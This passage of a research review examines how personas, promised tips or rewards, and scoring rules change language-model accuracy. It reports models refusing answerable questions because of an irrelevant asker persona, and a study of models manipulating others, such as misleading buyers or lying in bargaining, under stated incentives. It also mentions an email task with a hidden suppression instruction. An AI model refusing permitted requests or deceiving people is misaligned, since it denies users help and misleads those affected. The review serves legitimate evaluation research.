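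Zheng and colleagues compared roles from the question's own field, such as a lawyer for law questions, with roles from other fields, because an average over all subjects would dilute any benefit from a matching role. The matching roles scored 0.4 percentage points higher, which is statistically significant but amounts to about ten questions in 2,410.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose well above the no-role level if they picked the best of the 162 roles separately for each question, after seeing the results. With that many roles, chance alone could produce such a gain, so it does not show that most questions have a right role. If each role independently had a 2% chance of producing the right answer to a question, at least one would do so 96% of the time. When they trained classifiers to choose a role in advance, most did little better than a random choice, and for Qwen they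 did worse.

### What a role does to the writing

The premise that a role makes a model write like an expert has better support. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The prompt contained no role, a general expert role, or a role from a library of 38. They chose the library role either by taking the one whose text was closest in meaning to the question or by having Gemini Flash pick from a shortlist of close matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the anonymised answers out of five.

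| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 |
| General expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 |
| Closest role in the library | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 |
| Library role chosen by Gemini Flash | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 |

Depth rose, clarity fell and accuracy hardly changed. The library roles also made answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. The imitation evidently works, but here it affected the style much more than the facts. (The accuracy scores are one model's opinion of another model's open-ended answers, so they are weaker evidence than an answer key would be.)

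Answers given in a role scored slightly higher on requests for advice but lower on requests for an explanation. With roles chosen by Gemini Flash, advice averaged 4.403 across six criteria, against 4.376 with no role, while explanations averaged 4.319, against 4.435. A cardiologist's caution is part of a good answer to someone who reports chest pain on the stairs, but extra terminology mostly makes it harder to follow an explanation of how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

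### Whether the answers improve

Luz de Araujo and colleagues defined what a persona should do before measuring its effects. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 72 billion), all at temperature zero. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The 27 tasks contain 21,575 questions with known answers. Fourteen tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and seven are branches of competition mathematics. The rest are four reasoning tasks, a set of school arithmetic problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions.

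The basic measure is the difference a persona makes on a task:

Advantage(persona, task) = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it

An expert persona in the subject of the task should have an advantage of zero or more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues don't require a positive advantage because a good model should show its competence without being told to act like an expert. They wrote one expert persona for each task, such as "You are an expert in biology". They also had Gemma 2 27B name a broad, a focused and a niche expert for each question, for example in history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

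Expert roles raised accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. None of the question-specific experts significantly lowered its accuracy on any task, and the focused ones raised it on ten of the 27 tasks (37%). With niche experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on six tasks and better on three.

The range of 78% to 100% includes every task on which the test detected no difference. The smallest task has only 200 logic puzzles, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points either way. The test would usually miss a real change of 4 points in either direction, so a loss of that size would be counted as no harm. In a more sensitive test that pooled all the models and tasks, focused and niche experts produced significant gains, but broad and handwritten ones did not.

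A narrow role can contain information about how to answer, so this result may be weaker evidence for narrow roles than it looks. In one BIG-Bench task, the model reads a passage containing a false statement and has to answer from the passage. Gemma 2 wrote the expert roles with the help of worked examples, and one example describes an expert who applies information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for this task. Expert roles helped, or at least did no harm, in every model on tasks including this one and history. In physics and engineering, they did harm or failed to help.

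If a model really imitates a person with the stated knowledge, more stated knowledge should bring more correct answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call this fidelity. They ordered personas by education, by how closely their field matched the task, or by how specialised they were, and compared the expected order with the order of their scores. The measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

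For example, the six education levels, from "uneducated" to "graduate", make 15 pairs. If the scores follow the expected order except that the college and graduate personas swap places, τ is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. A result counted only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

Accuracy rose with the stated education level in 51% to 88% of tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models. The smaller Llama and Gemma models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant ordering by education level. The stated field made less difference, and 74% to 88% of the results for specialism were not significant. With all results pooled, each step up raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for education, 0.2 for field and 0.8 for specialism.

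A model can play a role faithfully without the role making it more accurate. Its accuracy can rise with the education level of the person it plays because it leaves out what it knows when playing an uneducated person, yet never exceed the accuracy of its own neutral answers. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed "expert" to "amateur" in their best-performing prompts for six models on three benchmarks, and accuracy fell in all 18 cases.

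### Names and favourite colours

To test irrelevant attributes, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used 12 names and six favourite colours. They defined robustness as the result for whichever persona did worst:

Robustness(task) = lowest advantage among the irrelevant personas

The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Irrelevant personas had a significant effect on 14% of tasks in the best case (Qwen2.5-3B with colours) and 59% in the worst (Llama-3.1-8B with names and Llama-3.1-70B with colours). Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

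Taking the worst persona makes a negative result more likely by chance. Suppose the scores for the 12 names and the neutral prompt differ only by luck. Each of the 13 prompts is then equally likely to score lowest, so the neutral prompt scores lowest one time in 13. In the other 92% of cases, at least one name scores below it and robustness is negative. With six colours, robustness would be negative 86% of the time.

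Significance tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. If each name has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck, and the tests are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 12 names will look significantly worse. For six colours, the chance is 14%. The worst case is reasonable to measure if any of the names might appear in a prompt, but the resulting percentages aren't comparable with those for experts, which don't come from picking the worst of a dozen.

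Even so, luck can't explain everything. It would not produce a drop of almost 30 points on a task with at least 200 questions, and 59% is far above 26%. The pooled analysis, which averages over personas instead of taking the minimum, also found significant losses from names and colours. It is less clear whether the models got more questions wrong or only phrased their answers differently, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues extracted answers by matching text patterns. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can exaggerate sensitivity.

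### Short and long roles on MMLU

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reported more negative results after testing expert roles of different lengths on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. Accuracy was 71.6% without an expert role. It fell to 68.0% with a minimal role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens, or about 740 fewer correct answers than with no expert role. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B. The baseline used the model's default system prompt, which already describes it as a helpful assistant, but deleting that prompt in a separate run changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

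The long mathematician role includes sound advice, such as double-checking every operation and watching for sign errors. The model had no opportunity to follow it, because Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D immediately after the question, before the model could write any working. The result might be different if the model reasoned first.

Hu and colleagues also compared expert personas matched to each subject with the average of all 12 of their personas, which include a critic and a storyteller. The last two models in the table are small and were trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

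| Model | Default prompt | Matched expert | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matched expert persona lowered accuracy in every model, but its accuracy was always within 3 points of the average persona's. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from having a persona in the prompt, whatever its expertise. Testing filler text of the same length would show whether any added text has the same effect.

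The collapse in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy seems more likely to come from an odd interaction between the prompt and the scoring than from a loss of knowledge. In the social sciences, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, whereas a model that had lost its knowledge would guess and score about 25%. The "expert" persona for these subjects actually described a helpful assistant, and the model scored 68.0% with the same persona on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects.

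Expert roles raised some other scores. MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended tasks, and a second model scores the answers out of ten. Long expert roles improved writing and added 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but coding fell by 0.65. Each category has only ten tasks, though, and results differed between models. In the study's full comparison, Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories with matched expert roles, and its writing score fell from 8.05 to 7.45. Without a role, it correctly put the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice at 35/36, but when given the role of a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes below 3 instead of one.

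A long "safety monitor" role also raised refusals on JailbreakBench, which collects attempts to get around a model's safety training. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals in 79 prompts. The role describes someone who keeps firm boundaries against harmful content, so it works more like an instruction to refuse than a claim to knowledge.

### Very large gains and losses

Khan and colleagues offer the strongest recent evidence in favour of expert roles. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open models of up to 14 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and reading. In each prompt, they named an expert, such as a mathematician or physicist, and told the model to use that expert's knowledge to think step by step. They compared these prompts with the question alone and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

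The role prompt beat both the bare question and ordinary step-by-step prompting in about two-thirds of the combinations of model and benchmark. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that call for common sense, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 87.2% with step-by-step prompting to 94.4% with the role prompt. Gemma 3 12B had the largest gain, 44 points on the algebra problems of AQuA-RAT, but its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 85.4% with the bare question to 51.4% with the role prompt.

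Khan and colleagues report only the best role and wording for each model and benchmark, which makes the gains less convincing. For an open model, that is the best of six prompts (two roles, each in three positions), compared with a single attempt at the baseline. Even if the roles had no effect, the best of six prompts would often beat the baseline by chance. Khan and colleagues also ran no significance tests, and they caution against reading much into small improvements.

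The scoring also looks unreliable. Before its 44-point gain, Gemma 3 12B got 23.2% on AQuA-RAT, where guessing among five options gives 20%. Yet it solved about 85% of the school mathematics problems in another benchmark. The scorer looked for the first token that fitted the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and a page of algebra can easily contain one before the answer. The role may have helped mainly by making the answer easier to find. Playing a poet must have made Gemma 2 9B's answers harder to find, because it scored 3.9%, well below the 20% expected from guessing.

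Format may also explain some of the worst results. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave five small models 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks. Telling the model to answer as a practising physician lowered accuracy for every model on every benchmark. The largest drop was 21.5 percentage points, or 43 questions, for Phi-3 Mini on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. But Hariprasad cut off each answer after ten tokens, which is enough for an option letter but little explanation. Across all five prompt styles, about 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA answers contained no valid option. If enough of those came from the physician prompt, they could account for the whole drop.

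### When the prompt describes the asker

A prompt can also give the expert role to the person asking. Zheng and colleagues found that "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer". Akpinar and colleagues put inquiry personas before factual questions, and these had much larger effects in some models.

| Model and questions | No asker described | Asker on topic | Asker off topic |
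|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3, PubMedQA | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, PubMedQA | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, PubMedQA | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3, TriviaQA | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, TriviaQA | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

On general trivia, an off-topic asker hardly changed the newer models' accuracy. On biomedical questions, their accuracy still fell, though much less than Sonnet 3's did. The prompts also told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. This instruction is itself a role, and it made most models steadier.

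Many of the errors were refusals. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 questions on which giving the asker a persona unrelated to the topic changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 cases the models responded that they lacked the knowledge, and in 206 they declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with break-ins. In 35 cases the models adopted the asker's identity. For example, one responded that it could not name the river at the Iron Gate gorge because, as an orthodontist, it knew about dentistry. The models had answered these questions correctly without the personas, so missing knowledge does not explain the errors.

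Describing the asker as an authority did not reliably improve accuracy. Sonnet 3 got 37.8% of the hard science questions in GPQA right for high-authority askers and 33.0% for low-authority ones, but on the short factual questions in SimpleQA it got 8.4% right for high-authority askers and 10.4% for low-authority ones. Some descriptions also lowered the accuracy of the newer Sonnet 3.5. Its score on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the asker was described as someone who believes claims without checking them, and to 16.0% when the asker was described as a sceptic who demands sources.

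### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because studies report different figures. Suppose six roles change a model's accuracy by −2, −1, 0, 0, +1 and +2 points. Reporting the best role, as Khan and colleagues do, gives a gain of 2 points. Reporting the worst, as in the robustness metric of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, gives a loss of 2 points. The average change is zero. All three figures are correct, but someone who has to choose a role before seeing the results should expect a change close to the average.

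The effect of a role also depends on the task, even within one profession. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models sort patients by whether they should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or get emergency care. The role of an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points in emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 in primary care, and overall the two effects largely cancelled out.

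A change in the label threshold would produce this pattern. If the role makes a model more likely to answer "emergency", accuracy will rise on the emergency cases, which were suspected strokes, and fall on routine complaints. Abdullahi and colleagues describe personas as priors on behaviour, which fits this explanation, though the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it. A role that works well for a classifier on a test set made up mostly of one class may therefore work badly in use, where the mix of classes may differ.

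There is less for a role to improve on multiple-choice exams, because the question already specifies the subject and format, and a more professional tone doesn't raise the score. On open-ended tasks, judges give higher scores for structure and depth, which roles do change. This would explain how the same role can raise a writing score and leave an exam score flat, but not why exam scores fall. Hu and colleagues suggest they fall because following the role interferes with recall of what the model learned in pretraining.

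Hu and colleagues found that longer roles lowered accuracy on MMLU more, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that more specialised roles did slightly better. These findings appear to conflict, but a more specialised role need not be much longer. "An expert in Minoan civilization" is hardly longer than "an expert in history", and it adds information about the question, while a 150-token role mostly adds praise and general advice. The two studies also scored answers differently, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues let the models write out their responses.

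The effect of roles varies between model families in ways that size doesn't predict. None of the roles that Zheng and colleagues tried affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, while more roles lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-70B than of its smaller version. Hu and colleagues found larger MMLU losses in models whose training puts more weight on system prompts, with Llama among the most sensitive. A team that switches models therefore can't assume that a harmless role will remain harmless.

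### How far this reaches current models

None of these experiments includes a current frontier model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Most of the evidence on expert roles comes from open models released in 2024 or earlier, with up to 72 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 is the most capable general model given an expert role in these studies, and Khan and colleagues report single best results for it, without significance tests. The asker experiments include Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 but don't give the model a role.

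The largest gap in this evidence concerns models that reason before they answer. Khan and colleagues left them out, and Hu and colleagues included two small ones but scored their MMLU answers without letting them reason. Four of the five models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested do produce reasoning, and the emergency roles still changed their triage decisions. A role can therefore still affect a model that reasons, at least among medical models of up to 72 billion parameters.

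Stronger models also have less to gain from a role. A model that gets 97% of a benchmark right can improve by at most 3 points, but it can lose far more if the role leads to refusals or unreadable answers. The steadier trivia scores of Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that such losses have become rarer on easy questions. On harder questions, where a model still makes many mistakes, a role can change the score more in either direction.

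## Promises of payment, tips and penalties

A promised reward for correct answers gives a respondent no reason to change a label, even if the respondent believes the promise and wants the money. Suppose a moderator thinks a post is 55% likely to be toxic. If a correct answer earns $100, "toxic" is worth $55 on average and "not toxic" is worth $45. At $1, the figures are 55 and 45 cents, so "toxic" is still the better answer. In general, a label with probability *p* of being correct is worth *R* × *p* on average, so the most probable label is the best choice whatever the reward *R*. It is also the best choice under a flat fine for wrong answers, as long as the respondent can't abstain.

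Money can still affect a person's labels by changing *p*. A moderator paid $100 a post might read it twice, look up a slang term and end up 80% sure instead of 55%. Promising money to a language model might have a similar effect, because in the human-written text it was trained on, an offer of payment often comes before careful work. If so, accuracy should rise with a promise of payment and shouldn't fall as the sum grows.

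### Tips and labels in 2023

A social media post popularized the idea that models respond better when offered a tip. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested it on 11,000 items from 11 tasks, including toxicity, sentiment, sarcasm and grammar. Ten tasks require a label from a fixed list, and the other requires the answer to a mathematics word problem. The models, all long obsolete, were a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, run at temperature zero. Salinas and Morstatter extended the baseline prompt with either "I won't tip by the way" or an offer to tip a stated sum "for a perfect response!"

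| Added sentence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Won't tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

ChatGPT's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the baseline whatever the offer. Starting the prompt with "Hello." also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, so a change of this size isn't specific to money.

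Llama-2-7B gained 10.8 points when offered a $10 tip and lost 6.5 points when told there would be no tip, but its baseline was hardly better than chance. Random guessing would score about 42% if the tasks are equally large, because eight tasks have two possible labels, one has three, one has four and the mathematics task has no list to guess from. The model also gained 7.6 points when Salinas and Morstatter rephrased the question as a command without mentioning money. A model that can barely do a task may improve after almost any change that makes it produce usable labels, so the gain may not show that tipping works.

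The larger Llama models' results are harder to explain as imitation of human effort. Llama-2-70B did worse with every tip, and its accuracy fell further as the tip grew. At $1,000 it had dropped 8.1 points, or about 890 more wrong answers out of 11,000. All three Llama models did worse at $1,000 than at $1. Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are more robust to irrelevant text, which fits ChatGPT but not the largest Llama they tested. They don't explain why bigger tips reduced accuracy more. One guess is that an offer of $1,000 to label a film review resembles spam more than paid work, but the experiment can't test this.

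Salinas and Morstatter also compared which items the models got right and wrong under each prompt. In every model, the tipping prompts produced similar patterns of answers, and in ChatGPT so did the refusal to tip. Mentioning tips at all may therefore matter more than offering one. But ChatGPT's answers moved steadily further from those under "I won't tip" as the tip increased, so the amount had some influence.

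Comments that divided human annotators were not reliably the ones whose labels changed with the tipping prompts. Salinas and Morstatter tested this on the toxicity task, using comments with at least 100 annotators each. The correlations between annotators' disagreement and the variation in a model's labels across the prompts were weak, ranging from −0.16 for Llama-2-7B to +0.12 for ChatGPT.

These results are much less favourable to tipping than those of an earlier study by Bsharat and colleagues, who recommended it after human raters scored the responses to their prompts. The two studies measured different things, since raters may reward polished writing, which a toxicity label doesn't contain.

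### A bonus for each correct answer

Experimental economists pay people to do dull tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table, to see how pay affects effort. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model tried each task 20 times under each of five prompts, for a total of 3,680 answers per prompt. All five prompts asked the model to solve the tasks as accurately as possible.

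| Prompt | Distinctive text | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | (nothing added) | 68.5% |
| No pay | "There is no monetary compensation or bonus associated with your performance on these tasks." | 68.1% |
| Bonus | "You will earn a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer." | 68.6% |
| Human, no pay | "You are a human participant taking part in an academic research experiment", plus the no-pay text | 68.6% |
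| Human, bonus | The same human role, plus the bonus text | 68.6% |

The results for the bonus and no-pay prompts differ by half a percentage point, or about 18 answers out of 3,680. Telling the model it was human made no visible difference either.

The null result found by Belotti and colleagues doesn't rule out a small effect of the bonus. In their regression, which had separate terms for each model and task, the standard error for a difference between two prompts was 0.07 in log odds. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level, a true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%), or 0.2 in log odds. The observed half-point gap corresponds to 0.045 in log odds, so 0.2 is a little over 2 percentage points, or about 80 answers. By the same conversion, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the bonus runs from roughly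 −1 to +2 points.

That is precise enough to rule out a large average effect. The results for any one model are much less precise. Each model gave only 160 answers per prompt, so a change would have had to be about 10 points to be detectable. Real gains in some models could also cancel out real losses in others. Belotti and colleagues checked for this by comparing the bonus and no-pay prompts for every combination of model and task. Most differences were within 10 points, or two answers in 20, and they went in both directions with no obvious pattern, much as chance would produce.

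Several of the published *p*-values exceed 1, the highest being 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because the largest difference between any two prompts is about 0.7 standard errors.

The choice of tasks matters more, because on four of the eight the models already scored between 90% and 100% under the control prompt, leaving little room for improvement. If only the other four could improve, including Sudoku (25%) and counting zeros (27%), their scores would have had to rise by an average of about 4 points for the experiment to detect the gain reliably. Belotti and colleagues also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and marked longer responses wrong, so a model that reasoned for longer because of the bonus could have lost marks.

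### Encouraging and discouraging prefixes

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of pressure on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They put one of ten prefixes before each of 1,305 tasks, which included writing stories, planning holidays and explaining code. Eight prefixes were meant to motivate the model, for example through money, competition, guilt or punishment. The money prefix promised "a $1000 reward" for completing the task. The other two prefixes were meant to discourage the model, one by saying that "there is no point in trying hard".

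Each model rated its motivation for a task in one session and did the task in another. GPT-4o scored the work from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including quality, completeness and apparent effort. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the prefixes.

| Prefix | Reported motivation (1–100) | Overall performance (1–7) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
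| Reward of $1,000 | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
| Task is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

All eight motivating prefixes raised reported motivation on average, but performance fell significantly in 28 of the 40 combinations of prefix and model. It rose significantly in only one, Gemini with the competition prefix. Nahum and colleagues call the effects on performance mixed, which understates how often it fell. The $1,000 reward lowered performance in all five models. Effects on apparent effort varied more, and for Gemini the reward raised the effort score while lowering overall performance.

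The discouraging prefixes lowered both effort and performance in every model. The threat of punishment had the worst average performance of all ten prefixes, even though it was meant to motivate. This result fits Google Cloud's advice to remove threats from prompts.

These losses are hard to interpret for two reasons. The study had no control prompt with neutral filler text, so some of the loss may come from adding text, whatever it says. Nahum and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,000 tokens. Gemini's responses averaged 761 tokens without a prefix and 830 with the reward, so many were probably near the limit, and a response cut off mid-sentence will lose marks.

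Across tasks, higher reported motivation was associated with better performance, with average correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. This doesn't mean that motivation improved performance, because the tasks included physical actions that a language model can't perform and requests it ought to refuse, which would get low scores for both motivation and performance. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *do llms have desires* makes the related point that a model's report of how much it likes a task is arguably a prediction of how well it will do. The prefixes are a better test because they change the motivation rating while the task stays the same. Raising the rating this way did not improve performance.

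Promises did influence which tasks the models picked. When Nahum and colleagues offered two tasks and attached the $1,000 reward to one, the models chose that one 81% of the time on average. They chose a task described as futile only 12.5% of the time. A labelling prompt doesn't offer a choice between paid and unpaid options, because the promise covers every label equally.

### Whether a model has any effort to adjust

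Belotti and colleagues explain their null result by arguing that models have "no effort margin to adjust". In their view, a model, unlike a person, always makes its maximum effort, because a query starts a fixed computation that depends on the model's architecture, whatever the prompt says about pay.

This is close to the truth for a model that outputs a label immediately, because the amount of computation then depends mainly on the model and the length of the prompt, not on what the prompt promises. But the same amount of computation can produce different answers, just as a calculator does the same work for 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The tips changed the Llama models' labels because the added words were part of the input, so extra effort isn't needed to explain the change.

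Models that write at length don't use a fixed amount of computation, because each further token takes another round and the prompt affects how many tokens they generate. In the experiment by Nahum and colleagues, describing a task as meaningless shortened responses by 30%. Reasoning models can also vary how much they generate before they answer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4 as setting the depth of their own reasoning. The length of the reasoning can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) uses this variation by drawing eight responses to each item and sorting them by reasoning length.

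Many of the models that Belotti and colleagues tested reason before answering. Where the amount of reasoning was adjustable, they set it to "high", which let reasoning use up to 80% of the token limit. Their account of a fixed process therefore doesn't describe their own experiment well. They published token counts only for the control prompt, so we can't tell whether the bonus made any model reason for longer.

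*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) offers a better test because it varied effort and reward separately. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompts presented each task as a competition. A panel of three model judges, which did not see the prompts, compared two versions of each piece, so a 50% win rate means no difference.

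To test effort, Zhou and Ackerman told the models that the competition was important and that they needed to do well. Versions written with this instruction won 76.8% of the comparisons. To test reward, they first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and ranked the outcomes from those choices. They then promised that a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the model's entry won. Versions written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help. The models wrote no better when winning would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

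The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had held back for checking, so they were not just noise. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the same link earlier, and Zhou and Ackerman summarise the effects it found on task performance as mixed or null.

With the exhortation, these models produced better work than they do by default, at least in the judges' opinion. Some of the gain may come from length, since incident reports written with the exhortation were 66 words longer and the judges tended to prefer longer ones. So Belotti and colleagues seem to be right that promises of money don't help, but wrong about the reason, because the models had room to improve and offering a reward they preferred didn't lead them to do so.

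Instruction following explains most of this pattern. Models write more when told that good work is essential and less when told that there is no point in trying, without wanting anything in either case. A promise of $0.50 contains no such instruction, and it adds little to a prompt that already asks for maximum accuracy, as all five prompts in *Artificial Effort* did. Instruction following doesn't explain everything, however. When Zhou and Ackerman's prompts said that success would lead to a harmful outcome, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated outcome, even after they removed refusals. Stated consequences can evidently make the work worse, perhaps because safety training discourages models from helping a harmful cause.

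Longer reasoning doesn't always improve a label, so a promise that made a model reason for longer could lower its accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs, and finds that heavier reasoning went with worse performance on the complex ones. That correlation could arise because difficult questions draw out longer reasoning, but the study also capped the reasoning directly. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens on one benchmark, and a 32-billion-parameter version with 2,000.

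### Performance incentives in agent tasks

Companies often put incentives in system prompts without mentioning money, for example by telling a model that its users' satisfaction is its main metric. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested several kinds of incentive on six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 13,590 scenarios. They measured how far each model manipulated others, for instance by misleading a buyer about a product's defects. For each task they calculated a slope, the standardised change in manipulation as the incentive rises from none to moderate to high.

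In four of the six tasks, the incentive only restated or emphasised a goal the model already had, and the average slopes were small, between 0.010 and 0.079. In the other two, the incentive was built into the task, and the slopes were 0.181 and 0.250. The 0.250 slope comes from a bargaining game in which two agents split 100 tokens according to how much each claims to value them. The penalty for overstating the value was set at 0, 80 or 250 points. At 250 points, lying was a losing strategy, and five of the six models almost stopped doing it. This penalty changes which action is best, so it is closer to a stated scoring rule than to a promised reward.

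Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive has no effect unless the task or the reward also changes, but their averages support a weaker claim. They caution that slope sizes aren't directly comparable across tasks, because each task has its own measure of manipulation. The averages also hide large differences between models. In a task about sorting email, where the average slope was 0.079, restating the incentive clearly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, with slopes of 0.203 and 0.187, while the slopes for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were 0.011 and zero.

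### Which studies measured labels

Only Salinas and Morstatter measured classification labels, and they used models from 2023. Belotti and colleagues scored exact answers to puzzles, while Nahum and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman used models to judge open-ended work. Among the newer experiments, the email task is the closest to labelling, because the model had to assign one of four actions, such as "archive" or "flag as urgent", to each of 20 messages. But its prompt also contained a hidden instruction to suppress messages on a certain topic, so the score reflects whether the model followed that instruction more than how well it sorted the messages.

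The experiments on newer models therefore support the expectation that promising money won't make labels more accurate, but they don't show that it leaves the labels unchanged. When Salinas and Morstatter added a space to the start or end of ChatGPT's prompt, more than 500 of its 11,000 answers changed, while its accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points. A promised reward could change as many labels in a current model without visibly affecting its accuracy.

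## Scoring rules that ought to change the answer

Unlike a promise of $100, a stated scoring rule can change the best answer if it penalizes one kind of error more than another or lets the model abstain.

### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose a post has probability *p* of being toxic. Flagging a harmless post is a false positive and costs C_FP, while missing a toxic one is a false negative and costs C_FN. Flagging the post costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

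*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the penalties for a miss and a false alarm are equal, a model should flag a post when the chance that it is toxic is above 50%. If the penalty for a miss is four times as large, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The model should then also flag posts between 20% and 50%, such as "Only an idiot would vote for this bill", which has a 45% chance of being toxic.

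In log odds, the threshold falls from 0 to ln(0.25) = −1.39, which has the same effect as adding 1.39 to the log odds of every post. A model that followed the rule would therefore lower its threshold by this amount and separate toxic from harmless posts as well as before.

### When the model may abstain

Now suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining scores zero. Answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability of being right. This is positive when

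*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

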